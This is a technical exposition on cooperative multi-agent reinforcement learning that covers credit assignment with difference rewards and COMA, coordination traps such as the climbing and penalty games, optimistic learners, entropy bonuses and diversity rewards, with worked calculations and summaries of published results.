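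The best evidence that the ranking matters outside matrix games comes from StarCraft, where transfer to the larger map collapsed without it. Ordinary random noise inside the network did not help. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of maps, and the ranking lowered the win rate on the training map.

Learning to use the random numbers is also difficult. With five agents and five actions, random play wins less than 4% of the time, so the learner rarely succeeds. Training failed even when the researchers added extra rewards as hints.

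Random numbers cannot replace a fixed identity when the reward depends on which agent does what. In Kuba's game with ten agents, a random ranking can always split the team into two groups of five, but there are 252 ways to choose which five agents play 0, and only 2 of them win. The random ranking therefore raises the best return from 0.2% of the optimum to 0.8%. To do better, each agent has to know which half of the team it belongs to.

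## Working out which agent earned the reward

Agents that can tell themselves apart still have to learn who should do what, and a shared return is poor evidence for that. When both agents in the two-site search find the prize at A, the shared return reinforces both searches, although each agent's marginal contribution was 0. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out what each agent contributed.

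### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a *difference reward*: the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. For agent $i$ it is

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the joint action, $a_{-i}$ the teammates' actions and $c_i$ a default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. In the two-site search, the natural default is to stay at home. An agent then earns 1 if it finds the prize and its partner does not, and 0 otherwise.

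If agent 2 searches A with probability $q$, agent 1's difference reward averages $0.6(1-q)$ at A and $0.4q$ at B. The advantage of A over B is therefore

$$0.6(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.6 - q,$$

which is exactly the slope of the team return. The choice of default does not affect this result. If the default is "search A", then searching A always pays 0 and searching B pays $q - 0.6$ on average, so the advantage of A is again $0.6 - q$.

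Wolpert and Tumer also defined a version that needs no default, the *aristocrat utility*. It subtracts the average reward over all the actions that the agent might have taken, weighted by its current policy:

$$D_i = R(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, R(s, (a_{-i}, b)).$$

Agents' difference rewards need not add up to the team's reward. When both agents find the prize at A, the team earns 1, but their difference rewards add up to 0. When two people lift a piano that neither can lift alone, their difference rewards add up to 2, although the team again earns only 1. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every subgroup only if the agents do not interact.

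Dividing the reward fairly can give an agent the wrong incentive for the team. The *Shapley value*, for example, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. In the two-site search, agent 1's share would be the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to its partner. The advantage of A becomes $0.4 - q/2$, so agent 1 would prefer A until its partner went there more than 80% of the time. The team does better if agent 1 switches to B once its partner goes to A more than 60% of the time.

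### Why the average gradient does not change

A fixed baseline does not change the expected gradient, and neither does one that depends on the teammates' actions, as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action.

Let $b$ be such a baseline. It may depend on the history $h$, on the teammates' actions, and on chance events that agent $i$ cannot influence, such as the location of the prize. Hold all of these fixed. The agents draw their actions independently, so agent $i$'s action still follows $\pi_i(\cdot \mid h)$, and $b$ is now a constant. The subtracted term contributes

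$$b \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h) = b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline's expected contribution to the gradient is zero for any values of the fixed quantities, so it is also zero on average over them. A baseline that wrongly estimates what the team would have earned without agent $i$ adds noise, but it does not bias the gradient unless it depends on agent $i$'s action.

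So difference rewards point in the same average direction as the shared return. What they can change is the noise.

### How much noise they remove

At the saddle point of the two-site search, $p = q = 0.6$, the true gradient is zero, so every update is noise. The shared return is nonzero in 76% of episodes, while the difference reward is nonzero in only 24%. The table gives the average squared size of agent 1's update for several signals.

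| What agent 1 learns from | Mean squared update |
|---|---|
| Team return | 0.182 |
| Difference reward, default "stay at home" | 0.058 |
| Team return minus a constant baseline of 0.76 | 0.044 |
| Aristocrat utility | 0.032 |
| Exact expected return of the joint action, minus its average over agent 1's actions | 0.016 |

The difference reward cuts the noise by about two thirds, but a constant baseline cuts it more. With only two agents, most of the noise comes from the size of the return, which any sensible baseline corrects for.

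Difference rewards become more useful as the team grows. Suppose ten pairs of agents each run their own two-site search, and the team earns the total number of prizes found. An agent's difference reward depends only on its own pair. The shared return also varies with how many prizes the other nine pairs find, and a constant baseline cannot remove that variation. With a suitable constant baseline for each, the shared return is ten times as noisy as the difference reward.

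Better credit helps much less when success needs everyone at once. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, work through a case in which $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with even odds, and the team earns 1 only if all of them choose 1. A single episode gives a gradient that points the right way with probability $0.5^N$, which is one in 1,024 for ten agents. In all other episodes the return is 0 and nobody learns anything. (Their proposition is stated for a team that earns 1 whenever all the agents match, but at even odds the exact gradient of that reward is zero, and the proof uses the all-ones version.)

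The aristocrat utility would barely improve on this. An agent learns something whenever all its teammates choose 1, regardless of its own choice, so its chance of a useful episode is $0.5^{N-1}$, or one in 512. Learning is hard because the team rarely succeeds, and no way of dividing the credit can make it succeed more often.

Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that sees every agent's observations and actions during training. In a task where one agent had to tell another which landmark to visit, the second agent reached the right one 84% of the time, against 32% when each critic saw only its own agent's information. MADDPG helped less when agents had to spread out over several landmarks. With three agents, collisions fell from 0.375 to 0.209 per episode and the average distance to a landmark fell from 1.858 to 1.767. With six agents, the distance barely changed,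 from 3.350 to 3.345.

### Estimating what would have happened

To compute an agent's difference reward, the trainer needs to know what reward the team would have received if that agent had acted differently. In a simulator, the trainer can sometimes find this out by rerunning the step with a different action. Otherwise, the trainer has to estimate it.

COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a critic. The critic learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from this point on if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$ then learns from

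$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, b)).$$

The last row of the noise table shows COMA with an exact critic that is not given the prize's location. This version has the least noise because its critic also averages over that location.

In practice, critics are inexact. COMA compares an agent's action with its alternatives, so it needs good value estimates even for actions the agents rarely try. If both searchers almost always go to A, the critic is trained on few visits to B, and its estimate of their value is unreliable just when a good one would help the agents separate.

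*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) therefore does without a critic. Its algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility from the reward function and sums it over the rest of the episode. When the reward function is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the immediate reward, which is ordinary regression. A critic would have to learn long-run values that shift as the policies change.

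The methods were tested on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs each. In one game, agents had to spread out over as many landmarks as there were agents. In the other, they had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size. On the landmark game, Dr.ReinforceR and COMA both did well with three agents but fell short with larger teams, though Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA. With five or eight agents chasing the prey, COMA did worse than plain REINFORCE with a shared reward. Unlike the other methods, Dr.Reinforce knows the true reward for every action that nobody took, so its results show how much perfect information about rewards helps.

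Castellini and colleagues also argue that their summed difference rewards have the same expected gradient as the shared return, but this is true only for single-step episodes. In longer episodes, the baseline they subtract at a later step depends on the state at that step, which the agent's earlier actions influenced, so the proof above no longer applies.

Dr.Reinforce can fail when an action's benefit comes later. Suppose agent 1 can open a door at step 1, which earns no immediate reward. At step 2, agent 2 collects a reward of 1 if the door is open, whatever agent 1 does at that step. Opening the door increases the team return, but agent 1's difference reward is 0 at both steps, because its action at step 1 earns nothing immediately and its action at step 2 doesn't affect the reward. Dr.Reinforce therefore gives agent 1 no reason to open the door. COMA does not have this problem if its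 critic is accurate, since $Q$ at step 1 includes the later reward. In the landmark game, an agent usually gets some immediate reward for each step in the right direction, so immediate effects are a reasonable guide.

### Two recent tests

*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* proposes SubMAPG, which trains agents on difference rewards in coverage problems. The paper proves that the difference reward gives an unbiased gradient for any single step. For whole episodes, SubMAPG sums the later difference rewards as an approximation, so the door example applies here too.

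In the coverage test, up to five agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid. Each covered the cells next to it, and the team's score at each step was the total value of the covered cells. SubMAPG learned faster than a method that gave every agent a global progress reward, the change in the team's score since the previous step. It also covered more on all three kinds of map, including when agents came and went during the run. However, the two methods differed in both how they assigned credit and what they rewarded. Apart from discounting, progress rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so they reflect little of how well the team covers the grid along the way. SubMAPG's difference rewards and the evaluation both counted coverage at every step.

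A second test gives cleaner evidence because its two versions used the same network and learning rule, and differed only in whether each agent received its difference reward or the whole team's score. Twelve agents followed twelve moving targets, and each target's score depended on its nearest agent. The agents trained on difference rewards again did better. When the policy was a graph neural network, which can handle changing numbers of agents and targets, only the version with difference rewards learned effectively.

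Ben-Gal and Tong tested the same idea on language models that solve grade-school math problems. Several agents each write an answer. Each agent is a small Llama model with its own adapter (a small set of trainable weights). A router picks one answer, and only that answer is graded. Each agent can learn from the shared grade, from a winner-take-all reward given only to the agent whose answer the router picked, or from an estimate of how much worse the team would have done without it.

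The winner-take-all rule is biased for the same reason as rewarding searchers for their own finds. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and both agents are right. Removing agent 1 would not lower the team's reward, but the rule gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. In eight small simulated systems where the researchers could compute everything exactly, training with winner-take-all always ended below training with the shared reward.

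Contributions were hard to estimate during training. The exact contribution, which the researchers computed by grading every answer afterwards, had 0.37 times the gradient noise of the shared reward. The estimate that a trainer could use had to fill in grades for answers that the router had not picked, and it divided by the router's probability of picking them. Those probabilities shrank as the router became more confident, and the estimate went from 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training to 15.4 times as noisy later. A modified signal without that division had 0.73 times the noise of the shared reward, but it did not make training more effective. Over seven runs with three agents, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the modified signal, 3.4 with the original estimate and 4.6 with the shared reward, differences too small to separate the methods.

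Contribution signals had a greater advantage over the shared reward in larger teams. With a router that picks at random, so that no probability gets small, the noise of a contribution estimate relative to the shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. In the nine-agent training test, copies of the same agent were placed in one team and each was trained on a different signal. The copy trained on its contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated twice the learning rate. At that rate, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, while none of the contribution copies did. With each signal at its own best learning rate, the contribution copy gained 8.3 points and the shared-reward copy gained 2.8.

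This is good evidence that less noise can improve learning, but it isn't evidence about dividing the work. Under a random router, an agent's answer doesn't affect the value of its teammates' answers, so no agent can be redundant in the way one can be in the two-site search. Winner-take-all is also unbiased under a random router, and the contribution signal did not clearly beat it (21 of 30 comparisons).

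### Bad equilibria survive good credit

Learning from a signal with the same average gradient as the team reward stops at the same policies. In the meeting game, two agents at the station each have a difference reward of 1, because the team would earn nothing if either were missing. An agent that goes to the park alone gets 0, so both stay at the station.

Difference rewards also don't move the saddle point in the two-site search. Two agents that run one network on identical observations still settle at $p = q = 0.6$ and earn 0.76. Two separate agents that have learned to search A with 99% probability still need about 250 units of time to fall back to 90%, because that calculation already used the exact gradient. Castellini and colleagues accordingly claim convergence only to a local optimum.

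### When nobody takes the minority job

In a large team, all the agents may learn the popular job and leave a necessary one undone. *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) named this after the social psychology effect in which each bystander at an accident is less likely to help when others are present. The resemblance is superficial, since the agents all receive the team's reward and gain nothing by shirking.

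Their test game is like crossing a fragile bridge. Each agent that crosses adds $1/(N-1)$ to the team's reward, but if all $N$ agents cross, the bridge collapses and the reward is 0. The best plan is therefore for exactly one agent to stay behind. Each agent knows its own number, so they could agree on which one stays. The researchers trained the agents with the policy-gradient method PPO and with QMIX, which learns how each agent's action affects an estimate of the team's value.

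| Number of agents | Average reward with PPO | Average reward with QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.16 |

At first the agents get no warning. If each of fifteen agents chooses among ten actions at random, the chance that all of them cross is $10^{-15}$, so crossing always seems to pay. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability that agent $j$ crosses. The slope of the team's reward in agent $i$'s probability is

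$$\frac{1}{N-1}\Big(1 - N\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j\Big).$$

This turns negative only when the product of the other agents' probabilities of crossing exceeds $1/N$. If they all cross with the same probability, that probability must be above $N^{-1/(N-1)}$, which is 0.72 for seven agents, 0.82 for fifteen and 0.92 for fifty. Policy-gradient methods usually add a small bonus for randomness to keep agents exploring, and the researchers argue that this bonus stops agents in large teams from ever reaching the required probability. All the agents therefore keep favouring the bridge, and none has a reason to stay behind.

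The saddle point is another reason. When every agent crosses with the threshold probability $\pi$, no agent can improve the return alone, just as at 0.6 in the two-site search. If each agent has a single logit for crossing, small differences between agents grow near this point at a rate of $\pi(1-\pi)^2/(N-1)$. The rate is 0.125 for two agents, 0.009 for seven and 0.002 for fifteen, so a team of fifteen takes nearly seventy times as long as a pair to settle which agent stays behind.

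The scores of exactly 0 probably overstate the failure. Seven agents that each cross 72% of the time earn 0.72 on average, because someone usually stays behind by chance. A score of 0 means all seven crossed in every test, which happens if each agent takes its most likely action during testing.

The policy resonance paper argues that the problem lies in exploration, not credit assignment. The equal-gradient proof supports this claim for policy gradient methods, because a difference reward would give every agent the same gradient. Policy resonance changes how the agents explore without changing the reward.

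### Help that nobody sees

An action's value can also depend entirely on what a teammate does later. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, by Radke, Larson and colleagues, studies agents that collect their own rewards and may share them by averaging over a team. In its example, visiting one place gives no reward but makes a reward available at another. An agent that keeps its rewards to itself gets 0 for that visit, while one that shares rewards gets part of whatever its teammates are collecting at that moment, so it learns sooner that the visit is worthwhile.

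Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to detect the effect of its own actions. In a team of $n$, an agent's own result makes up only $1/n$ of its reward, while the random variation from its teammates' results, if they are independent, shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent therefore needs roughly $n$ times as many episodes to detect its own effect as it would alone. Radke and colleagues prove that in a large enough team an agent's reward carries almost no information about its own actions, and they find that small teams can outperform large ones for this reason.

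Credit is even harder to assign when agents cannot see that a teammate helped them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, uses a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 if both doors open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Agents see only the nine cells around them, so whoever finds the key cannot tell whether a teammate left it there.

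Agents trained with any of nine methods, including COMA, QMIX, a version of PPO with a central critic, and a plain actor-critic, opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Those trained with COMA, QMIX and two related methods almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Telling each agent its own last action did help, because all the agents had memory and could now connect a later reward with having dropped the key. The plain actor-critic agents then opened both doors much more often than random agents, but their results varied widely between runs. The methods designed for teams still failed. Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation with an extra term in the gradient that accounts for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. Dropping the key leads to a reward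 only once the other agent has learned to pick it up and use it, so the marginal contribution of dropping it is close to zero at the start of training.

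## Rewards that punish failed coordination

Even perfect credit assignment cannot help when the best plan earns a reward only if every agent follows it and a failed attempt brings a penalty. Early in training, the agents act almost at random, so an agent that plays its part in the best plan usually has a teammate that does not. The agent then learns to avoid that action before its teammates learn to match it. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*.

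### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the standard example. Two agents each choose a, b or c without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b | Agent 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
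| Agent 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team does best if both choose a. But suppose each agent starts with a partner who picks all three actions equally often. Its actions then earn, on average:

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| b | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| c | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Both agents learn to prefer c, which never gives a negative reward. Agent 1 should choose a only when agent 2 chooses a more than 61% of the time, assuming agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between b and c.

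When both agents choose c, the team earns 5, but this is not an equilibrium because agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. The switch raises the expected reward only once agent 2 chooses a less than about 3% of the time, because the reward is −30 when one agent chooses b and the other chooses a. Once agent 1 chooses b more than five times as often as c, agent 2 also does better by switching to b, and the team earns 7. The agents stay there because the reward falls to −30 if either one tries a alone.

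Claus and Boutilier saw this sequence in simulations of Q-learning agents that learn the values of their own actions. They also tested agents that could see each other's choices and so learned the value of every joint action. These agents did not do much better in these games, because they still judged each action by averaging over what their partner was likely to do. Both kinds of agent reach an equilibrium if exploration decreases in the right way, but that equilibrium may not be the best one.

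### A trap for the exact gradient

In the two-site search, the team return pushes two agents apart when both are at A, and the main danger is a long delay. In the climbing game, the team return holds both agents at b. If each chooses a with probability $\varepsilon$ and b otherwise, the expected return is

$$7 - 74\varepsilon + 78\varepsilon^2.$$

A mismatch happens when only one agent tries $a$, so the expected loss from mismatches grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The gain comes only when both agents try $a$, so the expected gain grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. As the agents shift towards $a$ together, the expected return falls to about −10.6 and does not get back to 7 until each chooses $a$ 95% of the time.

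This is the exact return, so removing noise from the gradient changes nothing. Making the agents behave differently from one another would not help either, because their actions match both in the trap and at the optimum.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the optimum in games that punish failed coordination *shadowed*. If one agent deviates from the shadowed plan, the team can receive a lower reward than it would after any single deviation from a safer plan. In the climbing game, the team can earn −30 if one agent deviates when both were meant to choose *a*, but never less than 0 if one deviates when both were meant to choose *c*.

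Agents can get trapped even without a penalty for failed coordination. Peshkin and colleagues argued that gradient learning can stop at any strict equilibrium, where any agent that deviates alone lowers the return. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the payoffs of the meeting game. If $p$ and $q$ are the agents' probabilities of going to the park, the return is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, with slopes $3q-1$ and $3p-1$. Both slopes are negative when $p$ and $q$ are below one third, so agents that start there end at the station. The example adjusts $p$ and $q$ directly, but a softmax only multiplies each slope by a positive number, so the probabilities still move in the same directions. From random starting values of $p$ and $q$, direct gradient ascent ends at the station 22% of the time.

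A central learner that picked the joint action would avoid this trap, which arises because the agents must randomise separately. The central learner's return is twice the probability of "both at the park" plus the probability of "both at the station". This is linear in the joint-action probabilities, so it has no suboptimal local maximum.

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some tasks, policy gradient converges to a suboptimal joint policy from a whole region of starting points, however small the learning rate. In the paper's example, two agents each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same action, the reward is 10, 5 or 1, depending on the action. If they choose different actions, it is −30. All three matching pairs are local optima.

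They prove a similar result for *value decomposition*, the family of methods that includes QMIX. These methods combine one value function per agent into a value for the joint action, under the constraint that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. Even if a method can represent every value table that satisfies this constraint, gradient descent can get stuck before reaching the correct one.

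Penalties also keep modern methods from finding the best joint action. The *penalty game*, also from Claus and Boutilier, pays 10 if both agents choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. If one chooses a and the other c, they receive a penalty $k$, and every other mismatch pays 0. With a partner that chooses at random, a averages $(10+k)/3$ and b averages $2/3$, so an agent initially prefers a to b only if $k$ is above −8. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained three widely used policy-gradient methods on this game in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. All three reached 10 per round when $k=0$ but only 2 per round at every penalty tested from −25 to −100. In the climbing game, two of them earned 7 per round and the third earned 6.

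More exploration did not solve the problem. Adding noise to the advantages still led to a reward of 7 in the climbing game and 2 in the games with penalties, and so did giving the team a shared random signal to coordinate its exploration.

### Optimism about teammates

An agent could instead judge each action by the best result it can lead to. In the climbing game the best results are 11, 7 and 5 for agent 1's three actions and 11, 7 and 6 for agent 2's, so both agents choose a. In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a learner that does this by raising its estimates after good results and never lowering them. They showed that it finds the optimum when nothing in the environment is random.

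Optimism alone does not ensure that agents settle on the same convention. In the penalty game, a and c both have a best result of 10, so two optimistic agents may choose different ones. Purely optimistic exploration did poorly there in Claus and Boutilier's experiments, but agents that weighted each action's best result by the chance that their partner would match it reached an optimum every time.

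Random rewards cause a different problem, because an optimistic agent can mistake a lucky reward for evidence of a good action. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) tests a climbing game in which both agents choosing b earn 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the highest possible reward is now above the optimum's 11. The paper's *lenient* learner ignores most low rewards at first and counts more of them as it gains experience with an action. The table gives the average number of runs, out of 1,000, in which a pair found the optimum.

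| Pair of learners | Climbing game | With the random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary Q-learners | 463 | 469 |
| Two lenient learners | 992 | 998 |
| One of each | 469 | 0.8 |

The ordinary pairs found the optimum almost half the time, so learners that estimate values don't always fall into the trap. But one lenient agent cannot lead an ordinary one out of it. In the mixed pair with random rewards, the ordinary learner settled on c early, and the lenient learner eventually did too.

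Zhao and colleagues made policy gradients optimistic with a one-line change that sets every negative advantage to zero. A failure caused by a teammate's exploration therefore does not make the action less likely. The method earned 11 per round in the climbing game and 10 in the penalty game at every penalty tested. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked, it beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. In one kitchen, agents trained with another method left all the deliveries to one agent, while the optimistic agents learned to move in a circle and deliver faster. On the robot tasks, the optimistic method learned more slowly at first because it discards the information in bad outcomes.

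The theory behind this method is weaker than the results. Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimum remains a resting point of the clipped update, but this does not rule out other resting points. Suppose both agents in the climbing game choose b 99% of the time and a 1% of the time. The average return is 6.27, so both choosing b has an advantage of 0.73. With an exact critic, the clipped update still pushes the agents towards b, although about fifty times more weakly than the ordinary update. Since the method does little to move agents away from b once they have settled on it, it probably works by keeping them from settling there early. Zhao and colleagues warn that misleading random rewards can still misdirect learning. A softer version, which shrinks negative advantages instead of deleting them, may reduce this risk, but they did not test it on random rewards.

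With a critic that gives the value of each joint action, agents can be optimistic about their teammates without being optimistic about luck, because those values already average over chance. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace each joint value $Q$ with a multiple of $e^{\alpha Q}$, which widens the gap between the best joint action and the others. With $\alpha = 0.3$, agent 1's averages in the climbing game against a random partner become 9.4 for a, 4.7 for b and 2.2 for c, so a now ranks first, as it also does for agent 2.

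The required $\alpha$ is $\ln(1/\pi)/\Delta$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the teammates play their part in the best joint action and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best joint values. In the climbing game, this is 0.27 with a random partner and 1.15 with a partner who chooses action $a$ only 1% of the time. The convergence proof assumes a single best joint action, fixed joint values, and teammates who keep their initial policies while each agent learns. In practice, the algorithm uses the teammates' current policies and caps the stretched values to prevent overly large updates.

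*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets optimism as risk-seeking, where the risk comes from teammates' behaviour. In its grid world, two agents could reach a good joint position that was sensitive to mistakes or a worse one that was safer. Even with exactly computed values, risk-neutral learners often concentrated on the worse position, while learners using the optimistic update put most of their probability on the better one.

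*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the fact that agents without conflicting interests all prefer the same outcome, so each agent learns as if the others will aim for it too. The method found the best equilibrium in a range of matrix games and earned higher returns than seven other algorithms.

Agents can also anticipate their teammates' next updates, which is different from being optimistic about them. In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) let each agent compute its gradient against the policies that the others are about to adopt, and repeat this $K$ times before any agent updates its policy. This prevents agents from responding to out-of-date policies, and it improved results in StarCraft and simulated robots. The paper proves convergence only to a local equilibrium.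 If both agents in the meeting game lean towards the station, each anticipates that the other will lean further that way, and so shifts its own policy towards the station faster.

### Deciding as one agent

A single agent that chose every action for the team would avoid the trap, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ye and colleagues get around this by having one virtual agent choose the actions in turn, knowing the earlier choices. In the climbing game, it learns to match agent 2's action to agent 1's, so agent 1's actions a, b and c become worth 11, 7 and 5. At first, its choices for agent 2 are random, and action a still looks bad for agent 1. But each time the virtual agent tries action a for agent 1, it can improve its choice for agent 2, because there is no separate partner learning to avoid action a at the same time.

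After training, the method distils the learned policy into a separate policy for each agent. If every agent sees the full state, each can work out the whole team's plan and play its own part without communicating. Ye and colleagues prove that distillation then preserves any optimality guarantee of the single-agent learning algorithm. The proof does not cover agents with different partial observations, although Ye and colleagues also adapted the method to such tasks.

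Agents can instead keep choosing one after another after training, as in the XOR game, but then agents in a large team have to communicate many choices. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) examines which of those choices an agent needs to see. It assumes that the team's value is a sum of terms that each involve two interacting agents.

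In their example, three agents stand in a line, and each interacts only with its neighbours. The team earns 2 if all three choose action 0 and 1.2 if all three choose action 1, but when all choose action 1, no agent gains by switching alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. If agent 2 instead sees both neighbours' choices and agents 1 and 3 see no one's, the team can stay at 1.2, because agent 3 no longer follows when agent 1 switches.

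Ding and colleagues prove that it is enough for each agent to see the choices of all earlier agents who interact directly with it or with anyone later in the order. The proof assumes that agents see the full state and that no agent can improve its response to the choices it sees. In a line of 100 agents, this takes 99 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent sees all earlier choices. The last agent must still wait for the other 99, and finding the order that needs the fewest links is NP-complete.

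### Changing the reward during training

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, removes the poor peaks. Entropy is a concave function of the policy and is highest when all actions are equally likely. If its weight is large enough, the objective becomes concave and has a single peak.

In the meeting game, a weight just above 0.75 is enough to leave a single peak, where each agent goes to the park about 91% of the time and the team earns 1.66 instead of 2. If the bonus is then removed, gradient ascent takes both agents to always choosing the park, because they are already well above the one-third threshold.

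The climbing game needs far more entropy because its penalties are larger. An entropy weight of 20 guarantees a single peak, but at that peak the team earns about −1.6, and the agents choose c more than any other action, 41% and 45% of the time. The bonus keeps both agents close to random, and c is the best action against a nearly random partner. Reducing the bonus makes c even more likely, which leads back towards the trap. Zhang, Shi and colleagues call entropy a remedy but not a universal fix, since their guarantee needs a strong bonus and applies to the objective that includes the bonus.

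Training on other rewards can also help agents learn to coordinate despite a penalty. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies the stag hunt, a game in which the players receive separate payoffs. Two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns −10 and the other earns 3. From random starting points, policy gradient finds the stag equilibrium at most 16% of the time, and at most 2% if the lone stag hunter earns −100.

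In a two-action game with a shared reward, the odds cannot be this poor if both kinds of mismatch give the same reward, because the better equilibrium then attracts more than half of all starting points. The climbing game is harder because it has a safe third action, c.

Tang and colleagues draw new payoffs at random, train a pair of agents on each new game, and test all the pairs on the original game. With $N$ random games, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt the stag is at least $1-0.6^N$, which is over 99% for ten games, however large the original penalty is. If training is instead restarted on the original game, finding such a pair takes more attempts as the penalty grows.

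The approach also suits the penalty game, where the standard methods already find an optimum when $k=0$. Once both agents choose a, they keep choosing it after the penalty is restored, because neither gains by switching actions alone. In larger games, the designer has to choose which parts of the reward to vary. The $1-0.6^N$ guarantee holds only for the stag hunt.

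## Paying agents to be different

A designer who wants agents to stop copying one another can reward them for behaving differently. This is simplest when the agents explore separate copies of the same environment and have no task yet, because the reward for being different can then be their whole objective.

### What pooled entropy rewards

Let $d_i(s)$ be the share of its time that agent $i$ spends in state $s$, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these shares over all $m$ agents. The entropy of the pool, $H(\bar d) = -\sum_s \bar d(s)\log \bar d(s)$, is high when the agents together visit many states evenly. De Paola and colleagues split it into two parts:

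$$H(\bar d) = \frac1m\sum_i H(d_i) + \frac1m\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d).$$

The first part is the average entropy of the agents' own visits. The second is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of each agent's visits from the pool's, $\sum_s d_i(s)\log\frac{d_i(s)}{\bar d(s)}$, which is zero when the two match. The formula follows from writing $-\log\bar d$ as $-\log d_i + \log(d_i/\bar d)$ and averaging over all the agents' visits.

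Suppose two agents explore eight rooms and divide their time evenly among the rooms they visit.

| Visits | Average own entropy | Average divergence | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in rooms 1–4, agent 2 in rooms 5–8 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Both in rooms 1–4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Both in all eight rooms | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

The last row shows that identical agents can reach the maximum if each covers everything, but differences between agents matter when runs are short. If there are only two rooms and each agent has time to visit one, two agents that each toss a fair coin spread their visits evenly on average. In half of all episodes, though, they pick the same room, so their visits have zero entropy. Their average entropy per episode is 0.35, against 0.69 for agents that always split up. De Paola and colleagues therefore maximise the expected entropy of the visits made in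 a single episode.

Their algorithm, PGPSE, is REINFORCE with this entropy as the return. Every agent has its own softmax policy, and one update goes as follows:

1. Each agent runs one trajectory in its own copy of the world.
2. The trainer pools all the visited states and computes their entropy, a single number.
3. For each agent, the trainer adds up the scores of that agent's actions and multiplies the sum by the pooled entropy.
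4. After 40 such rounds, the trainer averages the results and moves each agent's parameters along its own average.

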